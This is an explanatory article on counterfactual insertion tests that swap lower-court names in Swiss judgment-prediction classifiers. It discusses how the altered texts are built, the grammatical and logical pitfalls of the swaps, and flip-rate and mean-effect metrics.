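# Counterfactual insertion tests for court names and other metadata in text classifiers

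## Why a classifier may learn to rely on the court's name

A counterfactual insertion test checks whether a text classifier relies on information that should not affect its answer. The tester changes one piece of metadata in a text, leaves the rest alone, and runs the classifier on both the original (the baseline text) and the edited version (the altered text). Metadata here means information about a text's origin or handling, such as a court, date, speaker or source, as opposed to the content the classifier is supposed to judge. Barring randomness in the classifier, any difference between the outputs comes from the edit. The most developed example is Lower Court Insertion, which tests models that predict the rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court.

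A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. A spam filter is one. Developers train it on texts whose correct labels they already know, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels more often. Given a new text, the model computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two labels, approval and dismissal, and raw scores $z_A$ and $z_D$, the probability of approval is

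$$p(\text{approval}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_D}}$$

This probability is the classifier's confidence in approval. A decision threshold, normally 0.5 when there are two labels, converts it into a prediction. A case at 0.51 and a case at 0.97 therefore get the same label, but a slight push would change the first prediction and leave the second where it was. (Some papers report the confidence in whichever label the model predicted, which with two labels cannot fall below 0.5.)

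### The Swiss prediction task

*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) presents a dataset of 85,268 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2000 to 2020. The task is to predict from the facts of a case whether the court approved or dismissed the appeal. Each decision is in only one language, and some languages have far more decisions than others.

| Language | All cases | Dismissed | Training cases | Approvals among the training cases |
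|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 49,882 | 77% | 35,452 | 8,369 |
| French | 31,094 | 77% | 21,179 | 5,197 |
| Italian | 4,292 | 80% | 3,072 | 625 |

The training cases run to 2014, the tuning cases cover 2015 and 2016, and the test cases cover 2017 to 2020. Niklaus and colleagues simplified the court's rulings into two labels, counting partial approvals as approvals and partial dismissals as dismissals. They dropped cases in which the main request received both kinds of ruling. They also dropped appeals that failed or lapsed on formal grounds, because the facts seldom contain the reason.

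A Swiss decision has four parts: a header, the facts, the court's legal considerations and the ruling. The models get only the facts. Court clerks told the researchers that the considerations take about 85% of the drafting time in most areas of law, so a prediction that needed them would come too late to be of much use. However, Niklaus and colleagues point out that the court drafts the facts together with the considerations and often words them to support its reasoning, so the facts are not a neutral record.

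Because dismissals are common, a program that always answers "dismissal" gets about 80% of the German test cases right. The researchers therefore preferred macro-F1, which averages separate scores for approvals and dismissals. The same program scores 44.5 out of 100 on this measure. Their best models used versions of BERT that can take in about 2,000 words and word fragments. BERT is a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. These models scored 68.5 in German and 70.2 in French, and no model in the paper scored above 60 in Italian. The models found some useful information in the facts, but not enough to settle most hard cases, so weak hints could still improve the score.

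### How the name becomes a cue

The Federal Supreme Court is the last level of appeal in Switzerland, and up to two other courts have dealt with a case before it arrives. It reviews a particular decision by the lower court (the court whose decision is under appeal). Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* that the Supreme Court often concentrates on specific portions of that decision and looks for flaws in the reasoning. An account of the facts can hardly avoid mentioning which court decided what, so the lower court's name ends up in the classifier's input.

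A short decision from September 2017, which Niklaus and colleagues reproduce, shows this. Its facts record only an appeal against a ruling by the Social Insurance Court of the Canton of Basel-Stadt, which had declined to consider a request to revise an earlier ruling. Without the court's name, little remains except some dates and the type of request. The appeal succeeded because the Basel court had turned the request away solely on the ground that an appeal against the earlier ruling was still pending, a legal error that any court could have made.

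Training does not distinguish legal grounds from other patterns that predict the outcome. If appeals from one court succeed more often than appeals from another, giving some weight to the court's name reduces the error on the training cases, so the classifier will tend to do so. In the French test cases, approval rates by canton of origin ranged from 9.5% for Bern to 26.7% for cases from federal bodies. Both of those groups are small, so it is safer to compare Vaud and Geneva, the two cantons that supply most of the French cases. Appeals from Vaud succeeded 17.0% of the time, and those from Geneva 21.8%.

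If a classifier had learned exactly that difference, replacing the original court's name with a Geneva court's in an appeal from Vaud would multiply the predicted odds of approval by about 1.36. A 45% chance of approval would rise to about 53%, changing the prediction from dismissal to approval. A 10% chance would rise to 13%, and the prediction would still be dismissal.

The court's name may help predict the outcome of an appeal if some courts err more often or send up a different mix of disputes, even though an appeal is not better founded because it comes from Geneva. Santosh and colleagues warn about such factors, which help prediction but have no legal relevance. The approval rates alone do not show that any model uses the name. They describe cantons, each of which may have several courts, and they come from the test years, whereas the models were trained on earlier years.

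### Comparing groups of real cases

Earlier work on bias in legal models mostly compared groups. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) counts a classifier as fair if it performs about equally well for every group, and tests this on four collections of legal texts, including the Swiss one. Its model scored 73.6 on cases from Eastern Switzerland and 63.9 on cases from federal bodies.

The ten-point gap may reflect the mix of cases rather than a regional bias. Public law, where the model does worst, makes up about 42% of the federal group and 27% of the Eastern Swiss one. The model scores 56.9 in public law and 83.4 in penal law. Chalkidis and colleagues compared the regions within each of those two areas, found Eastern Switzerland ahead in both, and concluded that the mix of cases does not explain the gap. That conclusion seems premature, because the lead is 14 points in penal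 law but only 1.4 in public law, and the federal group has only 1,308 training cases. A year earlier, Niklaus and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining why accuracy varied between cantons. The variation followed neither the number of cases nor the approval rate, and they could not rule out coincidence.

Even a clear gap in accuracy between federal and other cases would not show whether a model relies on the court's name. A model can do worse on federal cases because they are harder, without using the name at all. A model that relies heavily on the name can also be equally accurate across courts, or even more accurate as a result, since the name carries some information about the outcome.

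Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, came closer to holding the case fixed. They studied whether Chinese courts give similar crimes similar sentences. Their example is two thefts of a phone worth 4,000 yuan, one punished with six months in prison and the other with nine. Real cases never match in every detail, which makes it hard to decide which are similar, so they trained a separate model, a "virtual judge", on cases from each of seven regions, had all seven predict the prison term for the same test cases, and measured how far the predictions spread. They did the same with one model trained on cases with male defendants and one on cases with female defendants. The regional models disagreed much more than the two gender models.

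Here the test case stays the same and the model changes. The result therefore reflects differences between the regions' past sentences, and the cases behind those sentences still differ from region to region. It cannot show whether a single model would respond to a region's name. When Wang and colleagues tried their measure on artificial data in which every group had identical sentences, the virtual judges' predictions still differed slightly because trained models are imperfect. In tests that swap names, it is similarly hard to tell a real effect from noise.

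### Changing one thing in the same case

A researcher can create comparable cases instead of searching for them. Economists did this in studies of hiring, because employers see more of an applicant than researchers do, and two people who look alike in survey data may look different to an employer. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a field experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago and assigned the names at random. Applicants with distinctively White names needed to send about 10 résumés for each callback, and applicants with distinctively African-American names about 15. Because the assignment was random, the gap had to come from the names.

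The gap was not necessarily due to race, because a first name may also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using data on the education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship between that education and callbacks. Court names raise the same worry, because a name like "Social Insurance Court of the Canton of Basel-Stadt" conveys a place and a field of law as well as the court's identity. But a classifier is easier to test than an employer. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the experiment could only compare averages over many résumés. A trained classifier doesn't retain earlier inputs, so a tester can run the same case under a dozen court names and see the effect on that case.

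Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned the intuition into a definition for machine learning. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Take a person with protected attribute $a$ and other observed features $x$. Write $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ for the prediction the model would make if the attribute were $a'$ and the person's unobserved background factors stayed as they are. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

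$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. Both sides concern the same individual, with features $x$ and actual attribute $a$. On the right, the attribute takes the value $a'$ instead, and whatever depends causally on it changes too. Editing a name in a text does much less than that, which matters when it comes to saying what an unbiased model should do.

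The definition also explains why deleting the attribute is not enough. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that uses car colour to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group even if it never records race, because colour is a proxy for race. Similarly, a model may be able to infer the court from other wording in a facts section that omits the court's name.

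Equal treatment of groups does not guarantee fairness in this individual sense. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) disputes the claim that the 2017 definition amounts to demographic parity, the requirement that a model give favourable predictions at the same rate in every group. Silva argues that for any predictor with equal rates, one can describe a causal world that fits the data and in which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Similarly, a model might approve the same share of appeals from each court and still change its answer on particular appeals when the court's name changes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a measure that would capture this, the fraction of individuals whose predicted label would change with their group.

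The simplest version of the idea for text is to swap words. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposes swapping identity terms, such as "straight" for "gay" in "Some people are gay", and requiring the output to stay the same within a set tolerance. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) included such swaps in CheckList, a general toolkit for testing language models. Their invariance tests make a change that should not affect the label and count how often the prediction changes anyway. The tests do not require correct labels because they only compare predictions. When the researchers replaced place names in tweets about airlines, which should not alter whether a tweet is positive or negative, five sentiment classifiers failed between 6.4% and 20.8% of the tests. The classifiers date from 2019 and 2020, and some of the failures probably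 had little to do with places, since the same classifiers failed 3.8% to 10.4% of tests that only introduced a typing error by swapping two neighbouring letters.

Baumgartner (2022) credits the court version of the test to Ilias Chalkidis, a co-author of both the Swiss dataset and FairLex, and the lawyer Thomas Lüthi, who proposed it as a study of bias between lower courts. Baumgartner carried it out in *From Occlusion to Transparency*, a bachelor thesis at the University of Bern, by inserting the names of other courts into each case. Santosh and colleagues then applied it to a wider set of models and presented it as a counterfactual alternative to the group comparisons. A court's name takes up about seven words in a text of about 350, so the edit leaves about 98% of the wording unchanged.

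## How the altered texts are made

The first step is to find the words to replace. The facts of a Swiss appeal often name several courts, and the lower court is the one that heard the case last before it reached the Federal Supreme Court. Baumgartner had three legal experts, a lawyer and two law students, look up the lower court in the header of each decision and highlight its name in the facts.

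### Marking, cutting and inserting

The experts had to mark every court name that gave both the kind of court and the place, such as "Verwaltungsgericht" (administrative court) together with "Kanton Luzern", and only those names. They left out neighbouring words such as "beim" ("at the"). A later "Obergericht" (high court) with no place attached does not qualify, so it stays in the text, as does "Vorinstanz", the usual German word for the court below.

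All three experts marked the German cases, which allows a check of their consistency. For any two of them, the words both had marked came to between 88% and 96% of the words either had marked. The thesis prints agreement figures for court names and for sentences that support the judgment that are identical to the last decimal, so one of the two sets must be a copying error. The high figures probably belong to court names, which are easy to spot. The French and Italian cases don't allow a comparable check, because only one expert annotated the French cases and a second expert left the Italian ones after a handful.

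A program then replaced each marked name with a placeholder and recorded the original court in a separate field. It collected all the distinct court names from the cases in that language and substituted each one for the placeholder in turn, skipping the original. "Insertion" is therefore a slightly misleading name. Santosh and colleagues describe the same operation as replacing the court's name, and the program could not alter a facts section that never named its court.

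One of the German cases is an appeal decided in May 2020 by a woman convicted of defamation, who said that the trial court had never properly summoned her. Its facts include this sentence:

> Das Obergericht des Kantons Zürich verzichtet auf eine Stellungnahme.

("The High Court of the Canton of Zurich declines to comment.") With the Cantonal Court of Schwyz in its place, the sentence becomes:

> Das Kantonsgericht Schwyz verzichtet auf eine Stellungnahme.

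The altered sentence is correct German, and nothing of legal importance has changed.

### Which cases, and how many

Baumgartner selected the test cases by several criteria, so they are not a random sample of the court's work. She started with 108 decisions from 2015 to 2020, split evenly among the three languages and among criminal, civil and social law. Half were approvals, compared with less than a quarter in the full dataset. She favoured cases with short facts sections, though of at least 2,000 characters, and cases that the original model had predicted correctly. The experts rejected a few cases and added others. Baumgartner then dropped all cases from 2015 and 2016 because the developers had used those years to tune the models. That left 74 cases, of which 27 were German, 24 French and 23 Italian.

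These choices suited the thesis's main purpose of comparing the model's reasons with those of lawyers, but they are less suitable for a test of court names. Seven words have more influence in a short text than in a long one, and a model may be unusually confident on cases it gets right, which would make its predictions harder to flip. A flip rate from this set therefore does not generalize to all Swiss appeals.

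Santosh and colleagues report 1,127 instances in their text, but their table gives 351 for German, 391 for French and 312 for Italian, a total of 1,054. The larger figure includes the unaltered baseline texts. They also report 9 French and 16 Italian courts in their text, but the full list of names in the thesis shows 16 French and 9 Italian.

| Language | Cases stated | Baseline rows | Courts | Substitutions | All rows | Substitutions expected with one spelling per court |
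|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27 | 27 | 13 | 351 | 378 | 324 |
| French | 24 | 23 | 16 | 391 | 414 | 345 |
| Italian | 23 | 23 | 9 | 312 | 335 | 184 |
| Total | 74 | 73 | | 1,054 | 1,127 | 853 |

One French baseline is missing. Baumgartner reports that the model approved 47.83% of the French baselines, which matches 11 out of 23 but no whole number out of 24. So the lower-court test probably covers 73 cases, although both publications give figures that add up to 74.

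The last column gives the number of baselines multiplied by the number of other courts. The real set has 201 more substitutions than that, and much of the surplus probably comes from spelling. Baumgartner inserted the names without standardising them, so "Obergericht Bern" and "beim Obergericht Bern" were treated as two courts until she merged them when analysing the results. The German total of 351 is 27 times 13, which fits fourteen spellings with one left out per case. If that is what happened, a case from the Bern High Court also had its own court inserted under the other spelling, and this was counted as a substitution.

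The problem is worse in Italian. There are only 23 Italian cases, but the thesis counts 83 substitutions for the civil chamber of the Ticino appeal court and 63 for the canton's criminal appeal court, so these names must have been inserted several times per case. An average over all Italian rows therefore gives these two courts heavy weight. The thesis's counts for individual courts add up to 302, 312 and 332, which don't match its substitution totals, so percentages for a single court deserve some caution.

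Merging the spellings afterwards missed some variants. The French list has both "Cour de justice" and "Cour de justice de la République et canton de Genève", which are the same Geneva court with and without its address. It also lists the Cantonal Court of Vaud alongside several of that court's own divisions. Fixing this is tedious but easy. Before inserting any names, the tester can assign every spelling to one court and choose one standard form for each court. The insertions can then skip the original court under all its spellings. The tester should also decide whether a division counts as a separate court before seeing any results.

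### Other edits and what they test

Replacing one name with another is one way to alter a text, but there are others. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested large language models that grade customer-service calls, using three kinds of edit: changing words already in the transcript, adding a cue that was not there, and placing a header of metadata before the transcript. A fourth is removing a cue, such as a court's name, from the text. The four edits test different things when applied to court names.

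| Edit | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the name | The Zurich High Court becomes the Cantonal Court of Schwyz | Whether the prediction differs between the two courts |
| Add a name where none stood | A facts section that names no court gains one | Whether learning the court changes the prediction |
| Remove the name or use a neutral placeholder | "The High Court of the Canton of Zurich" becomes "the court below" | How far the prediction depends on the name that stood there |
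| Put a header before the text | "Lower court: Kantonsgericht Schwyz" on a line of its own | Whether the model uses metadata supplied separately from the facts |

The Swiss test uses only the first edit, swapping court names, so it cannot detect an effect that is the same for every court. Suppose that including any court's name raised the predicted chance of approval from 40% to 48%. Every swap would then produce a change of zero, while removing the name would lower the prediction by eight percentage points. But removal cannot show whether the model predicts a higher chance of approval with Schwyz's name than with Zurich's, so a tester needs both edits to measure both effects.

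Adding a name to a text also makes the text longer. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues added remarks, such as that the employee uses a screen reader. If the grade changes after an edit like that, the cause may be the extra words themselves rather than what they reveal. This is one reason to also run a placebo edit of similar length.

Simply deleting a court's name leaves an ungrammatical sentence, such as "Das verzichtet auf eine Stellungnahme", and the classifier may react to the error. An artificial marker such as COURT in capitals is no better if the training data contained no such markers. "Vorinstanz" is a natural placeholder for Swiss decisions because it already appears in them, fits almost any appeal, and does not identify a particular court.

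Adding the court name in a header leaves the wording of the facts alone, but the facts still name the true court. A header naming Schwyz above facts that name Zurich tests how the model handles a contradiction. To avoid this, the tester has to replace the court name in the facts with a placeholder, in the baseline text as well. Even then, a classifier trained only on facts sections has never seen such a header, and its reaction may have little to do with how it treats court names in their usual place. The edit is realistic for a language model that routinely receives metadata as a header.

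### When the altered text stops making sense

Replacing one court's name with another can make the sentence ungrammatical or the case impossible, and the classifier may respond to those errors as well as to the change of court.

Grammatical errors are the most visible problem. The experts marked only the court's name, so the article before it stays in the text when the name is replaced. This causes fairly little trouble in German because all 13 names end in "-gericht" and have the same gender, but the genitive still causes errors. In the defamation case, replacing the name in "der Beschluss des Obergerichts des Kantons Zürich" (the decision of the Zurich High Court) with "Kantonsgericht Schwyz" loses the "s" that the genitive requires. The stray "beim" causes a worse error in "Das beim Obergericht Bern verzichtet auf eine Stellungnahme", which reads roughly as "The at the High Court Bern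 declines to comment."

In French, the grammatical errors depend on which court name is inserted. Three of the 16 names begin with "Tribunal", which is masculine, and the other 13 with "Cour" or "Chambre", which are feminine. If "Tribunal fédéral" replaces the name in a case that originally said "la Cour", the text will say "la Tribunal fédéral". Judging by the list, most cases in the set probably come from courts with feminine names, so the three masculine names follow the wrong article much more often than the others. A model that is sensitive only to grammatical errors could then appear biased against those three courts. Italian has the same problem, since "Tribunale" is masculine and "Corte" and "Camera" are feminine.

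A grammatical template keeps the sentence grammatical when the court changes. The tester cuts the court's name along with its article and any preposition fused with it, and records which form the sentence needs. Each court then needs a short list of ready-made forms. Two endings are enough for the German names. The French names need three forms, one with a plain article, one after "de" and one after "à", so "le Tribunal", "du Tribunal" and "au Tribunal" correspond to "la Cour", "de la Cour" and "à la Cour".

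Other swaps produce good grammar and an impossible case. Five of the 13 German names belong to insurance or administrative courts, which do not hear ordinary criminal appeals. One is the Social Insurance Court of the Canton of Zurich, and the procedure puts it into the defamation case along with the rest. The French list even includes the Federal Supreme Court, which would then be hearing an appeal against itself. (It does sometimes reconsider its own rulings on request, which may be how its name got onto the list.)

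A name like "Zurich Social Insurance Court" also identifies the field of law, so a model could be responding to "social insurance" rather than "Zurich". Baumgartner's discussion of the results makes this harder to notice because it calls the Zurich Social Insurance Court a cantonal court and the Aargau Insurance Court an administrative one.

Matching courts by subject removes the problem but leaves fewer comparisons. In the defamation case, seven of the twelve possible replacements would remain. The loss seems acceptable, since the other five comparisons mix the effect of the court with the effect of its subject, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A tester who wants to study the effect of subject can compare two courts of the same canton that handle different fields.

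The hardest inconsistencies are elsewhere in the text, not in the court's name. In the defamation case, the sentence after the one about the High Court mentions the District Court of Meilen, which is in the canton of Zurich and whose decisions can't be appealed to Schwyz. A classifier that has learned Swiss geography from its training texts could still place the case in Zurich, and then the swap would understate how much the model relies on a case's origin. The contradiction might also affect the prediction in some unrelated way, and the output doesn't show which of these has happened.

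The obvious fix is to replace all linked mentions together. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues did this for gender, changing pronouns along with names. For ethnicity they ran two versions, one that changed only the name and one that also added matching linguistic cues, such as a few words of Spanish. Court tests could likewise run one version that changes only the court's name, to test reliance on the name, and another that also changes the district court, the canton and the public prosecutor, to test reliance on the region.

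The place where a crime happened is a fact of the case, and a reference to cantonal law may decide the outcome, so a tester can't safely change either to suit a new court. Masking other place names in both the baseline and the altered text is often safer, but the prose becomes less natural and the baseline no longer matches the original document.

The length of the inserted name can also be a problem, because the models of Santosh and colleagues cut a text into blocks of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) and process each block separately before combining the results. A longer name pushes the text after it along, so some words may end up in a different block. French names in the set run from two words to fourteen. The French facts sections average about 420 words, and many of them probably end near the first block boundary once they are split into tokens. Comparing names of similar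 length reduces the risk.

No set of rules will catch every absurdity, so a person or a model has to read the results. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to check that each rewritten transcript kept its original meaning. They retried failures up to three times and kept only the pairs that passed. A check for court names would need different wording, because naming a different court changes part of the meaning. The checker should determine whether anything besides the court has changed, and whether the case as described could have come from the court now named. The second criterion would catch both the social insurance court in a defamation case and the appeal from Meilen to Schwyz.

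Filtering can introduce its own bias. If texts with one court's name fail the check more often than texts with other courts' names, the remaining sample for that court is smaller and more selective. A tester should at least publish how many texts failed for each court.

### Occlusion

Lower Court Insertion grew out of occlusion, another test in the same thesis. Occlusion deletes part of a text and records how the prediction changes, to measure how much that part contributed. Baumgartner's legal experts had divided each facts section into sentences or parts of sentences and labelled them as supporting the court's ruling, opposing it or neutral. The program deleted these pieces without marking the gaps. If the model used the facts in line with the experts' labels, deleting a supporting sentence should make it less confident in the ruling.

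The program first deleted one sentence at a time, then every combination of two, three and four sentences with the same label. A German case has about nine neutral sentences, which give 9 single deletions, 36 pairs, 84 triples and 126 groups of four. The published dataset, *OcclusionSwissJudgmentPrediction* on Hugging Face, so grows from 1,033 rows for single sentences to 16,247 for groups of four. The 1,033 rows include the baselines, with all 24 French ones present.

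Deleting sentences changes much more of the text than swapping a court's name. Sentences average about 22 words in the German cases and 33 in the French, so deleting four French sentences removes nearly a third of the text. Deletion also removes everything else in the sentence. In the defamation case, the experts marked only one sentence as opposing the ruling, the one reporting that the Zurich High Court had rejected the woman's request to reopen her case. Deleting it removes both the rejection and one mention of the court, so either could explain a change in the prediction. Swapping the name keeps the rejection and changes only which court issued it.

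## Mean effects and flip rates

After swapping a court's name, the tester can compare the model's confidence and its label with those for the original case. A model can look sensitive to the swap by one measure and almost unaffected by the other.

Write $p_i$ for the probability of approval that the model gives the baseline text of case $i$, and $p_{i,c}$ for the probability it gives once the tester has put in the name of court $c$. The effect of the swap is

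$$e_{i,c} = p_{i,c} - p_i$$

A positive effect means that the name of court $c$ raised the predicted chance of approval.

Both terms have to refer to approval, because the confidence in the predicted label can stay the same when the prediction reverses. If a swap lowers the probability of approval from 0.52 to 0.48, the model switches from predicting approval to predicting dismissal, but its confidence is 0.52 both times, so the difference is zero. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues average the differences in the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the language model gives with each yes-or-no answer. A yes that becomes an equally confident no adds nothing to that average, but they also count flips, which catches such cases.

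### Averaging the effects

Suppose a tester replaces the court's name in five cases with the name of one other court. The numbers here are invented.

| Case | Approval, baseline | Approval, altered | Effect | Change in log-odds | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.04 | −0.16 | approval becomes dismissal |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.52 | −0.03 | −0.12 | approval both times |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.51 | +0.03 | +0.12 | dismissal becomes approval |
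| 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 | −0.20 | approval both times |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.01 | +0.11 | dismissal both times |

The mean signed effect is the plain average over the $N$ cases:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_{i,c}$$

The mean change across the five cases is −0.01. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, used this average to study how names affect models that score online comments for toxicity and sentiment. They replaced a pronoun in each comment with the name of a controversial public figure and averaged the change in score for each name. On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The average detects a consistent shift in one direction, but changes in opposite directions cancel. In the five cases, a total rise of 0.04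 offsets part of a total fall of 0.09.

The mean absolute effect ignores the signs:

$$\overline{|e|} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |e_{i,c}|$$

The unsigned mean is 0.026, more than twice the size of the signed mean. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses the same formula for its fairness score, where zero means that the prediction never responds to the sensitive attribute. The unsigned mean doesn't show whether the new court helped or hurt appellants.

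The Swiss test uses sign-split means, which average the $n_+$ positive effects and the $n_-$ negative effects separately:

$$m_+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{e_{i,c}>0} e_{i,c} \qquad m_- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{e_{i,c}<0} e_{i,c}$$

In the example they are +0.02 and −0.03. Together with the two counts they contain both of the other means, since

$$\bar{e} = \frac{n_+m_+ + n_-m_-}{N} \qquad \overline{|e|} = \frac{n_+m_+ - n_-m_-}{N}$$

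Separate means for rises and falls can mislead without the counts. Suppose 10 swaps lower the chance of approval by 5 percentage points each and 90 swaps raise it by 3 points each. The average fall is bigger than the average rise, yet the swaps raise the chance of approval by 2.2 points on average. Santosh and colleagues report the two means and their standard deviations without the counts, and infer a trend towards dismissal wherever the average fall is larger, but that inference needs the counts. The two means also differ from zero when the changes are pure noise, because each one averages only changes with the same sign.

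### Counting the flips

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the model predicts approval on the baseline text and 0 if it predicts dismissal, and let $y_{i,c}$ be the same for the altered text. The flip rate is

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,y_{i,c} \neq y_i\,]$$

where the bold 1 counts one for each case that meets the condition in brackets. Two of the five labels change, so the rate is 40%. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, define the same rate for medical AI agents whose decisions might change with a patient's demographic description, and they note that it discards direction. In the example one flip goes each way.

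A directional flip rate counts only one direction. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, who tested whether language models judge a statement differently depending on the speaker's gender, also define a conditional version, which divides by the number of cases that had the starting label:

$$\text{FR}^{1\to 0} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i=1,\ y_{i,c}=0\,] \qquad \text{CFR}^{1\to 0} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\,y_i=1,\ y_{i,c}=0\,]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\,y_i=1\,]}$$

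Both directional rates in the example are 20%, but the conditional rates differ because one of three approvals flips and one of two dismissals does. The distinction matters for models that mostly predict dismissal. In the Italian part of the Swiss test, the model approved only 22% of the baseline texts, so at most about 22% of comparisons could flip from approval to dismissal, while up to 78% could flip the other way. Conditional rates remove this imbalance because each is calculated only over the texts that could flip in that direction.

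Subtracting one directional rate from the other gives the change in the share of approvals. In the example, the model approves three of five cases both before and after the swap, so the difference is zero. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), which tests a smile classifier, describes its "classification sensitivity" as the likelihood of a flip in either direction, but the formula as written counts a flip to "smiling" as +1 and a flip away from it as −1, so opposite flips cancel. The paper also splits the cases by their first label, which avoids the problem.

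So far every comparison has had the baseline text on one side. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues compare every pair of versions instead. If the tester has $k$ versions of each case, one for each court, the flip rate over all pairs is

$$\text{FR}_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{c<c'} \mathbf{1}[\,y_{i,c}\neq y_{i,c'}\,]$$

If one of 13 court names leads to approval and the other 12 lead to dismissal, 12 of the 78 pairs disagree, or 15%. The flip rate against the baseline depends on which name was the true one. If the true name was the one that leads to approval, all 12 swaps flip the label; otherwise only one does, or 8%. Averaging the baseline rate over all 13 possible true names gives the rate over all pairs. The rate over all pairs is the better measure of the model's general sensitivity to court names, whereas the baseline rate shows how often the real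 prediction would have been different.

A third option is to count the cases in which at least one version disagrees with the others. The case with 13 names would then count as a full disagreement. This share can only rise or stay the same as the tester adds courts, so it can't be compared between tests with different numbers of them. With three versions and two labels, any disagreement is two against one, so exactly two of the three pairs differ. The share is then always 1.5 times the average pairwise rate and adds no new information. For example, one of the models that Chalehchaleh and colleagues tested scores 35% on this measure and about 23% on each pair.

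### Log-odds and temperature scaling

The probability of approval depends on the difference between the model's two raw scores, $z_A - z_D$. This difference equals the log-odds of approval, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a tester can measure the effect of a swap there instead. For a small change $\Delta$ in log-odds, the change in probability is roughly

$$e \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. The same change in the raw scores therefore shifts the probability of an undecided case nearly three times as much as that of a fairly settled one. Of the five cases, case 4 had the largest change in log-odds, but its probability moved by only two percentage points.

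Log-odds are the better scale for finding out what the model has learned. If the model adds a fixed amount to the raw score whenever "Geneva" appears in the text, the effect is the same in every case when measured in log-odds, but varies with the other facts when measured in probability. However, log-odds exaggerate differences at the extremes. An increase in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 is a change of 0.69 in log-odds, far more than anything in the table, but would not matter to anyone using the prediction.

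Probabilities have a further weakness, which is that neural networks tend to be overconfident. Of the cases to which such a network gives 90%, fewer than 90% turn out as predicted. Temperature scaling, which Baumgartner takes from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, corrects this by dividing the raw scores by a single positive number $T$:

$$p_T(\text{approval}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_A-z_D)/T}}$$

The tester chooses the $T$ that gives the highest probability to the known outcomes of a set of cases. A value above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5 but never across it, so the labels and flips don't change when the threshold is 0.5.

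The mean effects do change, by amounts that differ between cases. For example, in a case that starts at log-odds of 4, a swap that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 reduces the chance of approval from 98.2% to 97.1%. With $T=2$, the same swap reduces it from 88.1% to 85.2%, a fall more than twice as large. In a case that starts at 0.2, the same scaling halves the fall, from about 12 percentage points to 6. Measured in log-odds, every effect is divided by $T$, so the relative sizes of the courts' effects stay the same.

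Temperature scaling should be fitted to the court's actual rulings, but the code printed in Baumgartner's thesis uses the model's own predictions as the "ground truth". The model always agrees with its own predictions, so the fit cannot detect overconfidence. The code also passes the 0-or-1 label where the fitting routine expects a class probability. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so the flips are unaffected, but I would not treat the thesis's mean effects as calibrated probabilities. Santosh and colleagues describe temperature scaling only in a one-sentence footnote, which doesn't show whether their figures have the same problem.

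### The Swiss sign convention

The Swiss papers subtract in the opposite order, taking the confidence on the baseline text minus the confidence on the altered text. They call the result the explainability score:

$$S = C_{\text{baseline}} - C_{\text{altered}}$$

A positive score means that the inserted court lowered the confidence, and Santosh and colleagues read it as a push towards dismissal. The five cases would have a mean score of +0.01. Their sign-split means would be +3% and −2%, written as percentages because the papers report them that way.

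The lower-court figures can be read as "pro-dismissal" and "pro-approval" only if $C$ is the probability of approval. In the occlusion part of the same paper, however, a positive score means that the deleted sentence supported the model's prediction, which fits confidence in the predicted label. When the model predicts dismissal, that confidence rises as the probability of approval falls, so the two definitions give the same effect opposite signs.

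Baumgartner also defines a normalised score, which keeps $S$ when the model predicts dismissal and reverses its sign when the model predicts approval:

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the prediction is dismissal}\\ -S & \text{if the prediction is approval}\end{cases}$$

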